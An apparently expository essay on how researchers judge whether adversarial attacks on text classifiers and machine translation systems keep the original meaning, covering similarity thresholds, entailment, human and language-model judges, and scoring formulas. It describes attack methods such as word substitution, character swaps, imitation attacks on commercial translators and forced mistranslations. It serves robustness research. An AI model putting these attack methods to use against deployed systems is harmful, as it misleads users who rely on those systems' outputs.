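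Attack papers still rely on minimum similarity scores. *destroR*, the Bangla benchmark, checks meaning only by requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 according to LaBSE, a multilingual encoder. *destroR* acknowledges that LaBSE can overestimate similarity for very short texts and that no human annotators checked the results. It also reports that one of its published successful attacks changed the meaning of the original.

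### Encoders trained on labelled data

Herel and colleagues tried to fix the encoder instead of raising the minimum. They trained small classifiers on data that people had labelled for tasks such as sentiment, emotion and inference between sentences. Each classifier Cₖ turns a text into a vector, and the new encoder takes the average:

e(x) = (C₁(x) + … + C₇(x)) / 7

A sentiment classifier has to distinguish "good" from "bad", so its vectors for the two should differ. In the earlier example, the similarity between "This movie is so good" and the version with "bad" fell from 0.90 to 0.63, while the similarity to the version with "tasty" rose from 0.89 to 0.95.

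The encoder also helped in real attacks. Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler with different encoders and had five people judge a sample of the results. On offensive tweets, an estimated 30.7% of attacks with this encoder fooled the classifier and kept a similar meaning, compared with 20.4% with USE. On Yelp reviews, the figures were 36.7% and 7.2%, but the encoder's training data included Yelp reviews, so the tweets are the fairer test. The researchers had also selected the seven classifiers from more than 40 by testing them on 400 rated examples from Morris and colleagues' study. The encoder may therefore be best at catching the kinds of mistake that the attacks in that study make.

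Its treatment of "tasty" points to a more basic limitation. Training on sentiment makes an encoder sensitive to differences that affect sentiment, but it may ignore others. It is therefore useful for checking label preservation in film reviews, but less useful for checking whether a news item still names the right country. It could also share the victim model's mistakes. If a harmless synonym makes both models treat a positive review as negative, the encoder's score will indicate a large change in meaning, and the check will reject a valid example.

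### Two-way entailment

Another approach is two-way entailment, under which a program would accept x′ only if x entails x′ and x′ entails x. *AdvEntuRe* (2018) uses the standard definition of entailment, in which one sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is true.

An example in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, shows why both directions of entailment matter. The sentence "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running". If an attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the shorter sentence, it no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy. A test that only checks whether x′ entails x would still accept the change, since "a girl is running" entails "a kid is running", but a two-way test would reject it.

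The same test rejects negations, antonyms and changed numbers, even when the two sentences share most of their words. It would also keep the correct label in fact-checking for both true and false claims, whereas the one-way condition used by Cen and colleagues does so only for false ones. But it is too strict if the goal is only to preserve the label, since it rejects harmless changes such as "film" to "play" in a sentiment task. It is also hard to apply to advice and questions. "Skip the film" is neither true nor false, so a program would first have to restate it as a claim, such as "The reviewer advises against the film".

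In practice, another model would judge entailment, and a search could exploit its mistakes just as it exploits an encoder's. The BERT models that Morris and colleagues attacked on SNLI and MNLI were entailment models of this kind. TextFooler changed their predictions in about 95% of cases, though some of the new predictions were correct because the attack had changed the text's meaning. But TFAdjusted, which has much stricter constraints, still succeeded in 7.2% of cases on SNLI and 14.8% on MNLI.

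## Asking people and language models whether an example is valid

A search can fool an entailment model just as it fools a classifier, so researchers also show altered texts to people, or to a large language model that takes their place. They usually ask one of three questions:

1. How similar are these two texts?
2. Does the change preserve the meaning?
3. What label does this text deserve?

The same edit can do well on one question and badly on another. The table shows how a careful reader might judge three one-word changes to "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd."

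| Change | How similar? | Meaning preserved? | Label deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" → "movie" | Very | Yes | Negative |
| "film" → "play" | Very | No | Negative |
| "Skip" → "See" | Quite | No | Positive |

Asking how similar two texts are produces ratings that are too high when the edit is small, because the answer reflects everything the texts share. In each row, nine of the ten words are the same, so a reader can fairly call the last pair similar even though the advice is reversed. Asking about the change instead directs attention to the one word that differs.

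The label question catches the reversal but accepts "play", because it tests nothing except the label.

### Blind labelling, raters and pass marks

A rater who labels x′ should not see x, its label or the classifier's prediction, since each suggests an answer. Raters should also not see one another's answers. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), two experts checked a language model's error reports under these conditions, using the same instructions as the model. An error counted only if both experts had flagged it.

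*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compared blind labelling with correcting a language model's labels. Two annotators first corrected the model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, and agreement was between 70% and 80%. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers went back to having annotators correct the model's labels. That method is poorly suited to testing a judge, because agreeing with a label one can already see is weak evidence that the label is right.

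Using several raters per text reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each rater is right 89% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 97% of the time. Mistakes on borderline texts are not independent, so extra raters help less there. Many attack papers used very few raters. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who surveyed earlier work, report that the original TextFooler study had two human evaluators and the BAE study had three.

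Raw agreement can look high by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement between two raters, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave answers at random but in the same proportions as before. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of texts. Then κ is 0.8 if each calls half of the texts valid (pₑ = 0.5), but 0.44 if each calls 90% of them valid (pₑ = 0.82). Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two raters.

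Questions answered on a scale also need a pass mark. Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 out of 5, while *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), which scores text generated by language models, used a pass mark of 9. The pass mark is part of the definition of a valid example, and changing it can alter a result as much as changing the attack.

### Studies with human readers

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers separate questions about paraphrase, naturalness and sentiment. Workers saw both texts for the paraphrase question but only the altered text for the other two, and they could answer "cannot tell" on sentiment. The researchers answered the questions themselves for a tenth of the sample. To take part, workers had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of a ten-question quiz. Each later page included one hidden control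 question to check that workers still met this standard.

The texts were Yelp reviews of at most 50 words that had fooled a classifier, 50 for each attack and level of strength. Half had gone from positive to negative and half the other way. The table gives the results at the stronger level, where the attacks had cut the classifier's accuracy from 97% to about 75%. HotFlip and TYC are attacks that replace words using the classifier's internal calculations.

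| Texts | Bad paraphrase | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 19% | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 81% | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 91% | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Workers rejected most of HotFlip's texts as paraphrases, but more than half still had the right sentiment. Similarity scores can also be too high when an edit is small. At the weaker level, HotFlip could change only one word, and its texts had an average BLEU score of 92.6 out of 100 against the originals, but workers called 69% of them bad paraphrases.

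Only 44% of those one-word edits kept the original sentiment, 13 points lower than at the stronger level. If an attack can change only one word, replacing the word that carries the opinion is an easy way to change the prediction. But with 50 texts in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used the label question on an unusual attack. The attack first changes a word or two of a review without trying to keep the meaning. It then replaces another word with a synonym, and succeeds if this second change alters the prediction. In one example, the first step changed a comparison with a bad high school production of *Grease* to a comparison with a bad production of musicals. Replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" then switched the prediction from negative to positive.

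For 100 successful attacks, three crowdworkers rated sentiment from 1 to 5 before and after the synonym replacement, and the researchers took the median. The sentiment stayed the same in 85% of cases when they made the replacement in the original sentence and in 71% when they made it in the altered one. The paper presents the 85% as the share that kept the same meaning, but the raters judged only sentiment. Both figures may also understate how often the label was preserved, because a pair counted as the same only if both texts were positive or both were negative. A text that was neutral before and after counted as a change.

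Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people, asking both the label question and the meaning question. Each participant first labelled five altered and five original reviews, mixed together and shown one at a time. None of the altered reviews was made from any of the five originals. Later, each participant compared four other altered reviews with their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved as "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4). About 200 participants came from a paid platform and had to pass two attention checks. The rest answered advertisements on LinkedIn and university networks. The table shows five of the nine attacks.

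| Texts | Labelled correctly | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.8% | – |

The paper's main finding is that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. They also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so part of the 28% is ordinary human error. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler and Kuleshov, people were not significantly less accurate than on unaltered reviews.

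BAE's 55.4% is hard to interpret because participants had to choose between positive and negative. The figure would be about the same whether the attack had reversed the sentiment of nearly half the reviews or made almost all of them so unclear that people guessed. The "cannot tell" option used by Xu and colleagues would have separated these cases.

Kuleshov's texts nearly always kept their label, but people rated their meaning as only "somehow" preserved. The sampling may have lowered such meaning ratings. The researchers sampled evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so heavily edited texts were probably more common in the sample than in the attacks' normal output. Texts with more edits tended to get lower meaning ratings, but the number of edits had no measurable effect on label accuracy.

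The widest gap between automatic scores and human judgment comes from a 2024 competition in which teams attacked misinformation classifiers. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report the results of their own entry. Human assessors found that 7% of its texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical, and the entry ranked last in the human assessment. The assessed texts all came from one fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them targeted one victim model, a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how the attack performs on other tasks.

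On that dataset and model, the attack always succeeded and scored 0.84 out of 1 on BLEURT, a model trained to measure similarity in meaning. The attack had also used BLEURT to choose the best of its candidates, so it had already selected for high scores. Fazla and colleagues suspect that many meanings changed because a language model supplied the replacement words, which can include antonyms, and that much of the nonsense came from deleting words. Because the assessors judged meaning rather than labels, the 63% doesn't measure how many texts had a wrong label.

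### AVLLM, a trained validity scorer

Human surveys are too slow to run at each step of an attack's search. Chiang (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave language models the same instructions, texts and questions as human raters, including texts from adversarial attacks. The models gave higher ratings to the texts that human experts rated higher. That is enough to rank attacks, but deciding whether a single text is valid also requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

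Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, built a scorer for this purpose, called AVLLM:

1. They ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS on about 15,300 reviews and news items, which produced 13,797 texts that fooled BERT.
2. GPT-4 compared each altered text with its original. Double brackets marked the changed words, and GPT-4 wrote a brief analysis before giving a score from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning).
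3. The researchers trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 12,000 of these pairs to produce an analysis and a score of its own.
4. They set a pass mark ε, and an altered text counts as valid if it scores at least ε.

The instructions are to judge how similar the two texts are in meaning, which is close to the first of the three questions. The brackets partly compensate for this by marking the change, but small edits can still receive scores that are too high. One of the example answers supplied to GPT-4 gives a 5 to a review of Éric Rohmer's film *The Lady and the Duke* in which "lady" has been changed to "woman", so that the review names a film that does not exist.

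Before training AVLLM, the researchers compared GPT-4 with human raters. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, first as usually reported and then after each judge removed the invalid texts.

| Attack | As reported | After human judgment | After GPT-4's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
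| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-4 came within about seven points of the human result for every attack. Fewer than a quarter of TextFooler's successes were valid by either measure, whereas people in the survey of 378 gave 86% of its texts the correct label. The two studies used different texts, but they also asked different questions, and a strict test of whether an edit preserves meaning rejects many edits that don't change whether a review is positive or negative.

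AVLLM gave exactly the same score as people in 86% of cases and came within one point in 99%. GPT-4, which had supplied AVLLM's training data, matched people exactly in 72%. The human raters were five of the paper's authors, who followed the same instructions as GPT-4. The paper does not state how many texts they rated.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks. AVLLM's average scores for different attacks, victim models and datasets ranged from 1.25 to 2.67, so most texts were near the bottom of the scale. Giving every text a 2 would be within one point of the human score whenever people chose 1, 2 or 3.

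Raising the pass mark by one point can also greatly reduce an attack's measured success rate. TextFooler fooled BERT on 93.9% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, but this falls to 50.3% when only texts that scored at least 2 count, and to 16.0% when the pass mark is 3. Even a score of 3 does not guarantee that the meaning survived. GPT-4 gave that score after an attack had changed "far more witty than it is wise" to "not more funny than it is wise", which negates the original comparison.

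AVLLM can also be used inside an attack to reject candidates before they reach the victim model. On Rotten Tomatoes, with a pass mark of 3, four attacks succeeded 52.3% of the time on average. GPT-4 rejected about 28% of the successful texts. Counting only those it accepted, the success rate was 37.8%, compared with 25.6% for the same attacks with their usual constraints. The filter therefore helped the attacks find more valid texts, although the average time for a successful example rose from 2.9 to 34.1 seconds.

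### GPT-4o's labels in the *LBA* study

*LBA* asked GPT-4o the label question and also had ten volunteers label the sentiment of altered texts, with 50 texts per attack from each of two collections. The table shows the share of altered texts that received the original text's correct label, and the ranges cover five attacks on BERT.

| Collection | GPT-4o, originals | GPT-4o, altered texts | People, altered texts |
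|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 91.5% | 61–66% | 63–70% |
| IMDb | 93.3% | 61–92% | 64–91% |

GPT-4o and the volunteers both ranked the new attack first and an older one, HLA, last on both collections. But they judged different texts, so the matching rankings don't show that GPT-4o can replace people, or how often the two would agree on the same text. GPT-4o's texts came from attacks with a very small query budget (50 queries for a Rotten Tomatoes review), while the volunteers' came from attacks with about twice as many. More queries let an attack find better substitutions, so the volunteers may have had easier texts.

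The human check also lacks a baseline, because no scores are reported for the volunteers on the unaltered reviews. If they had labelled 89% of those correctly, as the participants in the 2023 survey did, the IMDb result of 91% would suggest that the best attack did almost no damage. Having ten readers per text makes each average more stable, but 50 texts are a small sample of what an attack produces.

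GPT-4o also reported that it fully understood 38% of the new attack's Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 16% of its news items, although it labelled 87% of all the news items correctly. A topic is often recognisable from a few words, so a news item can keep its label after most of its content has become hard to follow.

### When the judge shares the victim's weaknesses

A language model used as a judge may share the victim model's mistakes, as may an encoder trained on labelled data. In the extreme case, the same model is both victim and judge, and it judges each example by assigning a label. It would then repeat the wrong label that each successful attack had caused, and reject the example as invalid. The measured success rate would be zero, however many valid examples the attack had found.

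The *LBA* study avoids this extreme because the texts that GPT-4o judged had been written to fool BERT. But *LBA* also reports that, with the smallest query budget, attacks on a GPT-4o model succeeded on 71.7% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Synonym substitution can fool the model so often that its judgments can't be treated as ground truth. Some of the altered texts that failed GPT-4o's check may be valid examples that fooled both it and BERT.

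A weakness shared by the victim model and the model judging similarity can have the opposite effect, causing invalid texts to be accepted as valid. When Sultana and colleagues used one model for both roles, it gave high similarity scores to texts that had lost much of their content.

Researchers can calibrate a language model judge by having people label a sample without seeing the judge's answers, then measuring how often the two agree. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI responses, did this with six annotators and 90 responses, each labelled by two people. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%, κ = 0.76).

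However, a judge can agree with humans about as well as they agree with each other and still get clear cases wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a judge sort chatbot replies into four categories by what happened to a claim after the user disputed it. Agreement was κ = 0.52 between judge and human and κ = 0.54 between two humans. But where the two humans agreed, the judge chose the same category only 44.9% of the time. Merging the categories into "keep" and "drop" raised this to 85.2%. A yes-or-no question about validity may therefore be safer than a fine scale, and a calibration study should separately report results for texts on which all the human annotators agreed.

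Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of text, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's hate-speech labels matched human labels in 86.4% of 7,838 cases, about the accuracy of the best dedicated detector in the original benchmark, and in 87.6% of a newer set of 900 texts. But the error rate varied with the model that had written the text. For texts written by OPT, most of the disagreements were harmless texts that the language model had labelled hateful. A judge calibrated on one attack's output may likewise be wrong more often, or in a different direction, on another's.

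Using a judge from a different model family should reduce shared mistakes. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, a Qwen model's verdicts on 100 texts matched human verdicts 80.9% of the time, but its verdicts matched GPT-5.4's only 73.4% of the time. The two judges evidently made some different mistakes. Comparing their verdicts can identify doubtful texts for people to read, but it cannot reveal errors that both make.

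For attacks, the calibration sample should consist of altered texts that fooled the victim model, with enough texts from each attack to compare the attacks. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of 50 texts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points; with 500 texts, it is about 3.5. The judge's error rates can help correct a reported success rate. If the attack uses the judge during its search, people need to label texts from the end of that search, because the search will have favoured texts that the judge wrongly accepts.

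## Translation attacks that must keep the source meaning

A sentence has many correct translations, so nearly every translation would count as an error under the test used for classifiers, f(x′) ≠ y. A definition for translation has to measure how much of the reference's meaning the output has lost.

For translation, the condition that y is still the correct label also changes, to the condition that y is still a good translation of x′. Changing "film" to "play" in a review keeps its sentiment label but makes the reference translation wrong, because a translation has to convey nearly everything in the source. Preserving the label is therefore almost the same requirement as preserving the meaning in translation.

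Before 2019, researchers judged most attacks on machine translation only by how much they damaged the output. That year, Michel and colleagues proposed that an adversarial example should keep the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of the translation. A good system translates equivalent sentences equivalently, so if an edit that keeps the source meaning drastically changes the output, the system is at fault.

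### Source similarity and target damage

The definition needs two similarity scores between 0 and 1. The source similarity s_src(x, x′) compares the original sentence with the altered one. The target similarity s_tgt compares an output with the reference y, once for the original sentence and once for the altered one. The damage to the translation is the relative drop in target similarity:

d_tgt = (s_tgt(y, f(x)) − s_tgt(y, f(x′))) / s_tgt(y, f(x))

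If the score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the relative drop, d_tgt, is 0.25. If the altered sentence gets an equal or better score, d_tgt is 0. Michel and colleagues chose a relative drop because some language pairs are easier than others. French–English translations usually score higher than Czech–English ones, so their scores can fall by more points.

The two parts add up to a single measure of success:

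S = s_src(x, x′) + d_tgt

An attack succeeds if S > 1, or equivalently if d_tgt > 1 − s_src. Since 1 − s_src is the damage to the source, the attack must damage the translation more than it damages the source. Suppose an edit turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly" and the system translates the new sentence perfectly. The translation then differs from the old reference about as much as the edited source differs from the original, so S should stay near 1. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both s_src and d_tgt, and using S only when a single number is needed.

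### Three attacks on a French–English system

Their main experiments used chrF for both similarities. One of the attacked models was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a sentence word by word, with a fixed vocabulary of 40,000 words. The attack used the model's gradients to estimate which single replacement would most reduce the probability of the reference translation. It made three replacements per sentence, under one of three rules. The table gives average scores, scaled so that 100 is the threshold for success, and shows how the attack changed "Pourquoi" in "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") under each rule.

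| Allowed replacements | "Pourquoi" becomes | Source chrF | Drop in target chrF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | "construisant" (building) | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| The 10 nearest words in the embedding space | "interrogez" (interrogate) | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| The same word with letters swapped | "Puorquoi" | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

Only the character swaps have a sum above 100 here. Their sums were also above 100 in the other eleven combinations of language pair, network type and vocabulary, ranging from 102.8 to 109.3. The nearest-neighbour attack never reached 100, and the unconstrained attack did so once, with 100.5.

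The unconstrained attack's score of 99.88 is harder to accept. It is only 0.12 below the threshold and seven points above the nearest-neighbour attack's score, even though the attack turns "Why do this?" into something like "building do this?". Its source score stays high because chrF counts every word the attack left unchanged as a match.

The character swaps succeeded partly because of a weakness in this particular system. The attack used only misspellings outside the vocabulary, and the LSTM converted all unknown words to the same placeholder. A reader can easily recover "Pourquoi" from "Puorquoi", but the LSTM received only the placeholder. With an LSTM that split unknown words into smaller known pieces, the drop was 19.75 instead of 23.60, which still gave a sum of 107.73.

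### How well the scores match human ratings

Michel and colleagues chose a metric by comparing three candidates, BLEU, chrF and METEOR, with human ratings. METEOR matches words between two sentences and also credits shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases. French speakers rated 900 pairs of original and altered sentences, 300 for each attack, with equal numbers of sentences with one, two or three changed words. English speakers rated 1,200 pairs of reference translations and model outputs, with 900 of the outputs coming from altered sentences and 300 from originals.

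The raters judged similarity of meaning on six levels:

- 0: completely different, or one sentence is meaningless
- 1: same topic but different meaning
- 2: some key information differs
- 3: same key information but different details
- 4: essentially the same meaning, with some unnatural expressions
- 5: essentially the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed

Two people rated each pair, and an expert settled any disagreements. The table shows the correlation between each metric and the final ratings, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The last column covers only the French pairs with swapped letters.

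| Metric | French sources | English outputs | French, letter swaps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 | 0.274 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.319 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 | 0.383 |

chrF came first in every column, though its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically significant. It was the best of three rather weak options. A correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in the French ratings (0.586² ≈ 0.34). For letter swaps, the attack that chrF ranks best, it accounts for only 15%. If raters gave most of the misspelled sentences similar scores, there was little variation to explain, which would lower the correlation.

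Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78. The average chrF is well above 78 for letter swaps and just below it for nearest neighbours. But 78 has not been tested as a pass mark, and many bad pairs could also score above it.

### Two typos and a missing month

Michel and colleagues give one attack as an example of failure. It changed "C'était en Juillet 1969." to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969.", which a French reader would still understand. The system's translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The attack kept the source meaning but damaged the translation, which lost the month and became ungrammatical. Yet the attack's source score is 54.46 and its target drop is 0, so the sum is far below 100.

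The source score is low because chrF compares sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and two typos in so short a sentence break up most of the longer ones. All 21 single characters still match, but only 14 of the 20 pairs do, and the share keeps falling with length, to 4 of the 16 six-character sequences. The six shares average 54.46%. The nonsensical "construisant faire cela ?" scores 49.0 against its original on the same metric, only about five points below the source with typos, which is still easy to read.

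The score doesn't drop because the reference, "This is from July, 1969.", uses the present tense, although the French sentence is in the past. The original output, with "This was", scores about 34.3 against this reference. The broken output scores about 35.0 because "This is" happens to match, which makes up for the loss of "July". Since the score rises slightly, the formula sets the drop to 0.

chrF does better when the output collapses completely. In another example, three misspelled words in a sentence about lawsuits reduced the translation to "de plus.", which is not even English. The source score was 80.89 and the drop 84.06, so the sum was about 165.

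### Whether the two scores can be added

Adding the scores treats one point of source similarity as equal to one point of target damage, but source similarity is measured in chrF points, while target damage is a percentage of the system's original score. The LSTM's translations of unaltered French sentences averaged 57.49 chrF, so the 23.60% drop from letter swaps is about 13.6 points. If both scores were in points, the sum would be about 100.2 instead of 110.2. Almost all of the attack's margin over 100 therefore comes from dividing by the original score. The division also makes weak systems look easier to damage, since a 13.6-point loss would count as 45% for a system that started at 30.

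The human ratings cannot show whether the points are equivalent. Doubling every score or adding ten to it leaves a correlation unchanged, but could change whether an attack meets the threshold.

Adding the two scores also lets a high one make up for a low one. An attack with a source similarity of 30 and a target drop of 75 would succeed with a total of 105, even if its altered sentences were gibberish. The verbal definition requires the source meaning to survive, so it would reject this attack. Separate thresholds would follow the definition more closely, with a minimum source similarity for x′ to be valid and a minimum target drop for the attack to succeed.

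In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) counted an attack as successful if the translation's BLEU score fell below half its original value. They reported source similarity separately, using a sentence encoder, but did not make it a condition for success. On one English–French system, their attack succeeded on 69% of sentences, compared with 37% for the nearest-neighbour attack, with average similarities of 0.85 and 0.82 respectively. In one published example, the attack changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence about a road experiment, and the French translation lost the claim that the place was the most eager to take part. That is a real translation error, but the attack had also changed the meaning of the source.

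The choice of source metric matters as much as the formula. In their 2025 attack on Google, Ali and Baidu Translate, Wang and colleagues measured the target drop with chrF but the source similarity with embeddings. They did not add the two, but the sum would exceed 1 for 29 of their 30 combinations of attack, system and language pair. Even the attack that altered its sentences most had an average source similarity of at least 0.66, so a target drop of about a third would always have been enough to reach 1. A threshold of 1 means something different for each pair of metrics, and sums from different papers are not comparable.

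### Forcing a word into the translation

An attacker may want to cause a specific error rather than lower overall translation quality. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, note that some mistranslations are more serious than others. If a system is given "good morning", the output "fish bicycle" is a far less harmful mistake than "attack them". They describe one attack that removes a chosen word, such as "not", from the output, and another that replaces it with a word of the attacker's choice.

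The case in which changing 100°F to 102°F produced 22°C in German is of the second kind. 102°F is about 39°C, so 22°C is wrong for the altered sentence as well as the original. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) report the case in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They could not see inside Google Translate, so they trained a model to imitate its outputs, searched for attacks on the imitation, and then tried them on the real system.

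The general formula does count this attack as a success, but for the wrong reason. With the first German output as the reference, the source chrF is about 84 and the target drop is about 22, for a sum of 106. The sum would have been exactly the same if the system had correctly converted the new temperature to 39°C, because neither the correct "39" nor the incorrect "22" shares any characters with the "100" in the reference.

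Michel and colleagues suggest adapting the source and target similarity scores for attacks that force a word into the output. The target score would account for whether the forced word appears in the output, and the source score would account for whether x′ is free of any translation of that word. Here the output contains "22°C", and the source contains neither 22°C nor its equivalent, 72°F. The attack therefore passes both checks on the forced word, though a strict rule on meaning would still reject the change from 100 to 102.

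The check on the source prevents an attack from forcing "sleeping" into the output by writing "sleeping" in the input. For the same reason, in their larger test, where the goal was to flip a German word to its antonym, Wallace and colleagues barred the attack from inserting the antonym's translation or its known synonyms. On 200 sentences, the attack succeeded against the imitations of three commercial systems 77% to 88% of the time, after changing 10% to 13% of the input. Between 12% and 23% of these successful attacks also worked on the real systems.

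Other attacks lacked this protection. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, used a bilingual dictionary to check attacks on an English–Chinese system. They classed an example as invalid if the attack had added a Chinese word to the output and an English equivalent to the source, or had removed both, because the new output could then be correct. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

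| Attack | Goal | Reported success | Invalid share of successes | Success without invalid examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | Add a word | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Random replacement | Remove a word | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19.4% |
| TextFooler, adapted | Remove a word | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33.1% |
| Targeted Flips | Remove a word | 45.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% |

Replacing 30% of the input at random appeared to work on more than half of the sentences, mainly because it often deleted the word in question. The dictionary check can reject a fair synonym that the dictionary lacks, and it misses changes of meaning elsewhere in the sentence.

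Wu and colleagues then proposed stricter rules for removing a word's translation. The attack may not change the chosen source word, x′ must be fluent and meaningful, and none of the word's dictionary translations may appear in the output. The last rule matters because a new context can change which translation is right. For example, "working" may need one Chinese word when it means having a job and another when it means having an effect. They also tested only words that the system had translated correctly before the attack, which is similar to the first condition for classifiers. Under these rules, their attack succeeded in 73% of cases on the same system, and Seq2Sick succeeded in 47%.

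These rules protect the meaning of one word but allow the rest of the sentence to change. They would also reject the temperature example, because the attack altered the number that the system mistranslated. A source-similarity score covers the whole sentence but can miss a change to one word. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, forced a chosen keyword into the translations of more than 75% of sentences while keeping the source similar to the original. High similarity alone does not rule out that an attack added the keyword's source-language equivalent to the input.

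*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses embedding similarity and a model that tests entailment to judge whether an attack forced a whole message into the output, since searching for a fixed word is not enough. To set the minimum scores, the researchers had ChatGPT-4 write six versions of each target message, such as "you should be ashamed of yourself" for "shame on you", and took the lowest score among the six. This accepts different wordings, but one loose paraphrase can make the test too lenient.

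### Learned metrics and newer translation systems

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that the best systems of their time failed to translate texts with even moderate numbers of typing errors, although people understood these texts easily. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, repeated this kind of test on larger models. They replaced chrF with COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation, given the source, the output and a reference.

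They swapped two neighbouring letters in 10% to 100% of the words and fitted a straight line to the loss in quality. The table shows French–English results. The last column is the slope of the line, which estimates the loss if every word contained a swap.

| System | COMET, clean text | Points lost with every word altered |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS, trained on one language pair | 89.21 | 66.00 |
| Tower, a language model for translation | 89.63 | 27.64 |
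| NLLB, trained on 202 languages | 89.25 | 20.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.45 | 5.85 |

The four systems translated clean text almost equally well, but letter swaps hurt GPT-3.5 less than a tenth as much as they hurt OPUS. The strongest attack of 2019 was therefore much less effective against large language models. However, these swaps were random, and searching for the most harmful ones might do more damage.

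Peters and Martins also did not score source similarity. They gave COMET the clean source instead of the misspelled one, which assumes that the swaps preserve the meaning. That is reasonable for long words, but swapping the letters of the French "ne", part of a negation, produces "en", another word. Michel and colleagues had avoided this by swapping only inner letters and rejecting any result already in the vocabulary.

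Peters and Martins also used real social media posts that people had corrected by hand, so that each pair differed only in spelling and similar details. They translated both versions and scored both outputs against the corrected post, using a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. For English–German, OPUS scored 6.54 points lower on the misspelled version, while GPT-3.5 scored only 1.15 points lower. Human corrections are better evidence of equal meaning than any similarity score, but they limit the test to errors that people have made.

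Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, use learned metrics to measure both translation quality and whether a rewrite keeps the source meaning. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning to rewrite English sentences so that they would be harder to translate. They rewarded the model for lowering the estimated translation quality, with smaller rewards for good grammar and similar length. The cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the source x and its rewrite x′ should be at least 0.70.

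The similarity requirement is a soft constraint. The model loses 0.8 points of reward if similarity falls below 0.70, but gains 0.8 points for a drop of 0.16 in estimated translation quality. It can therefore increase its reward by abandoning the original meaning if the translation becomes bad enough, much as target damage can make up for source damage in the sum from 2019. A cosine of 0.70 is also a low minimum, because sentences with opposite meanings can score above 0.9.

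On sentences from a 2025 translation competition, the rewrites lowered the average quality score for English–Italian from 0.63 to 0.48. When the same language model without this training was told to make the sentences harder to translate, the score was 0.64. Ten German speakers rated English–German translations from 1 to 100. Accuracy averaged 56.5 for the originals and 41.3 for the rewrites, while the grammar score for the English sentences fell by less than three points.

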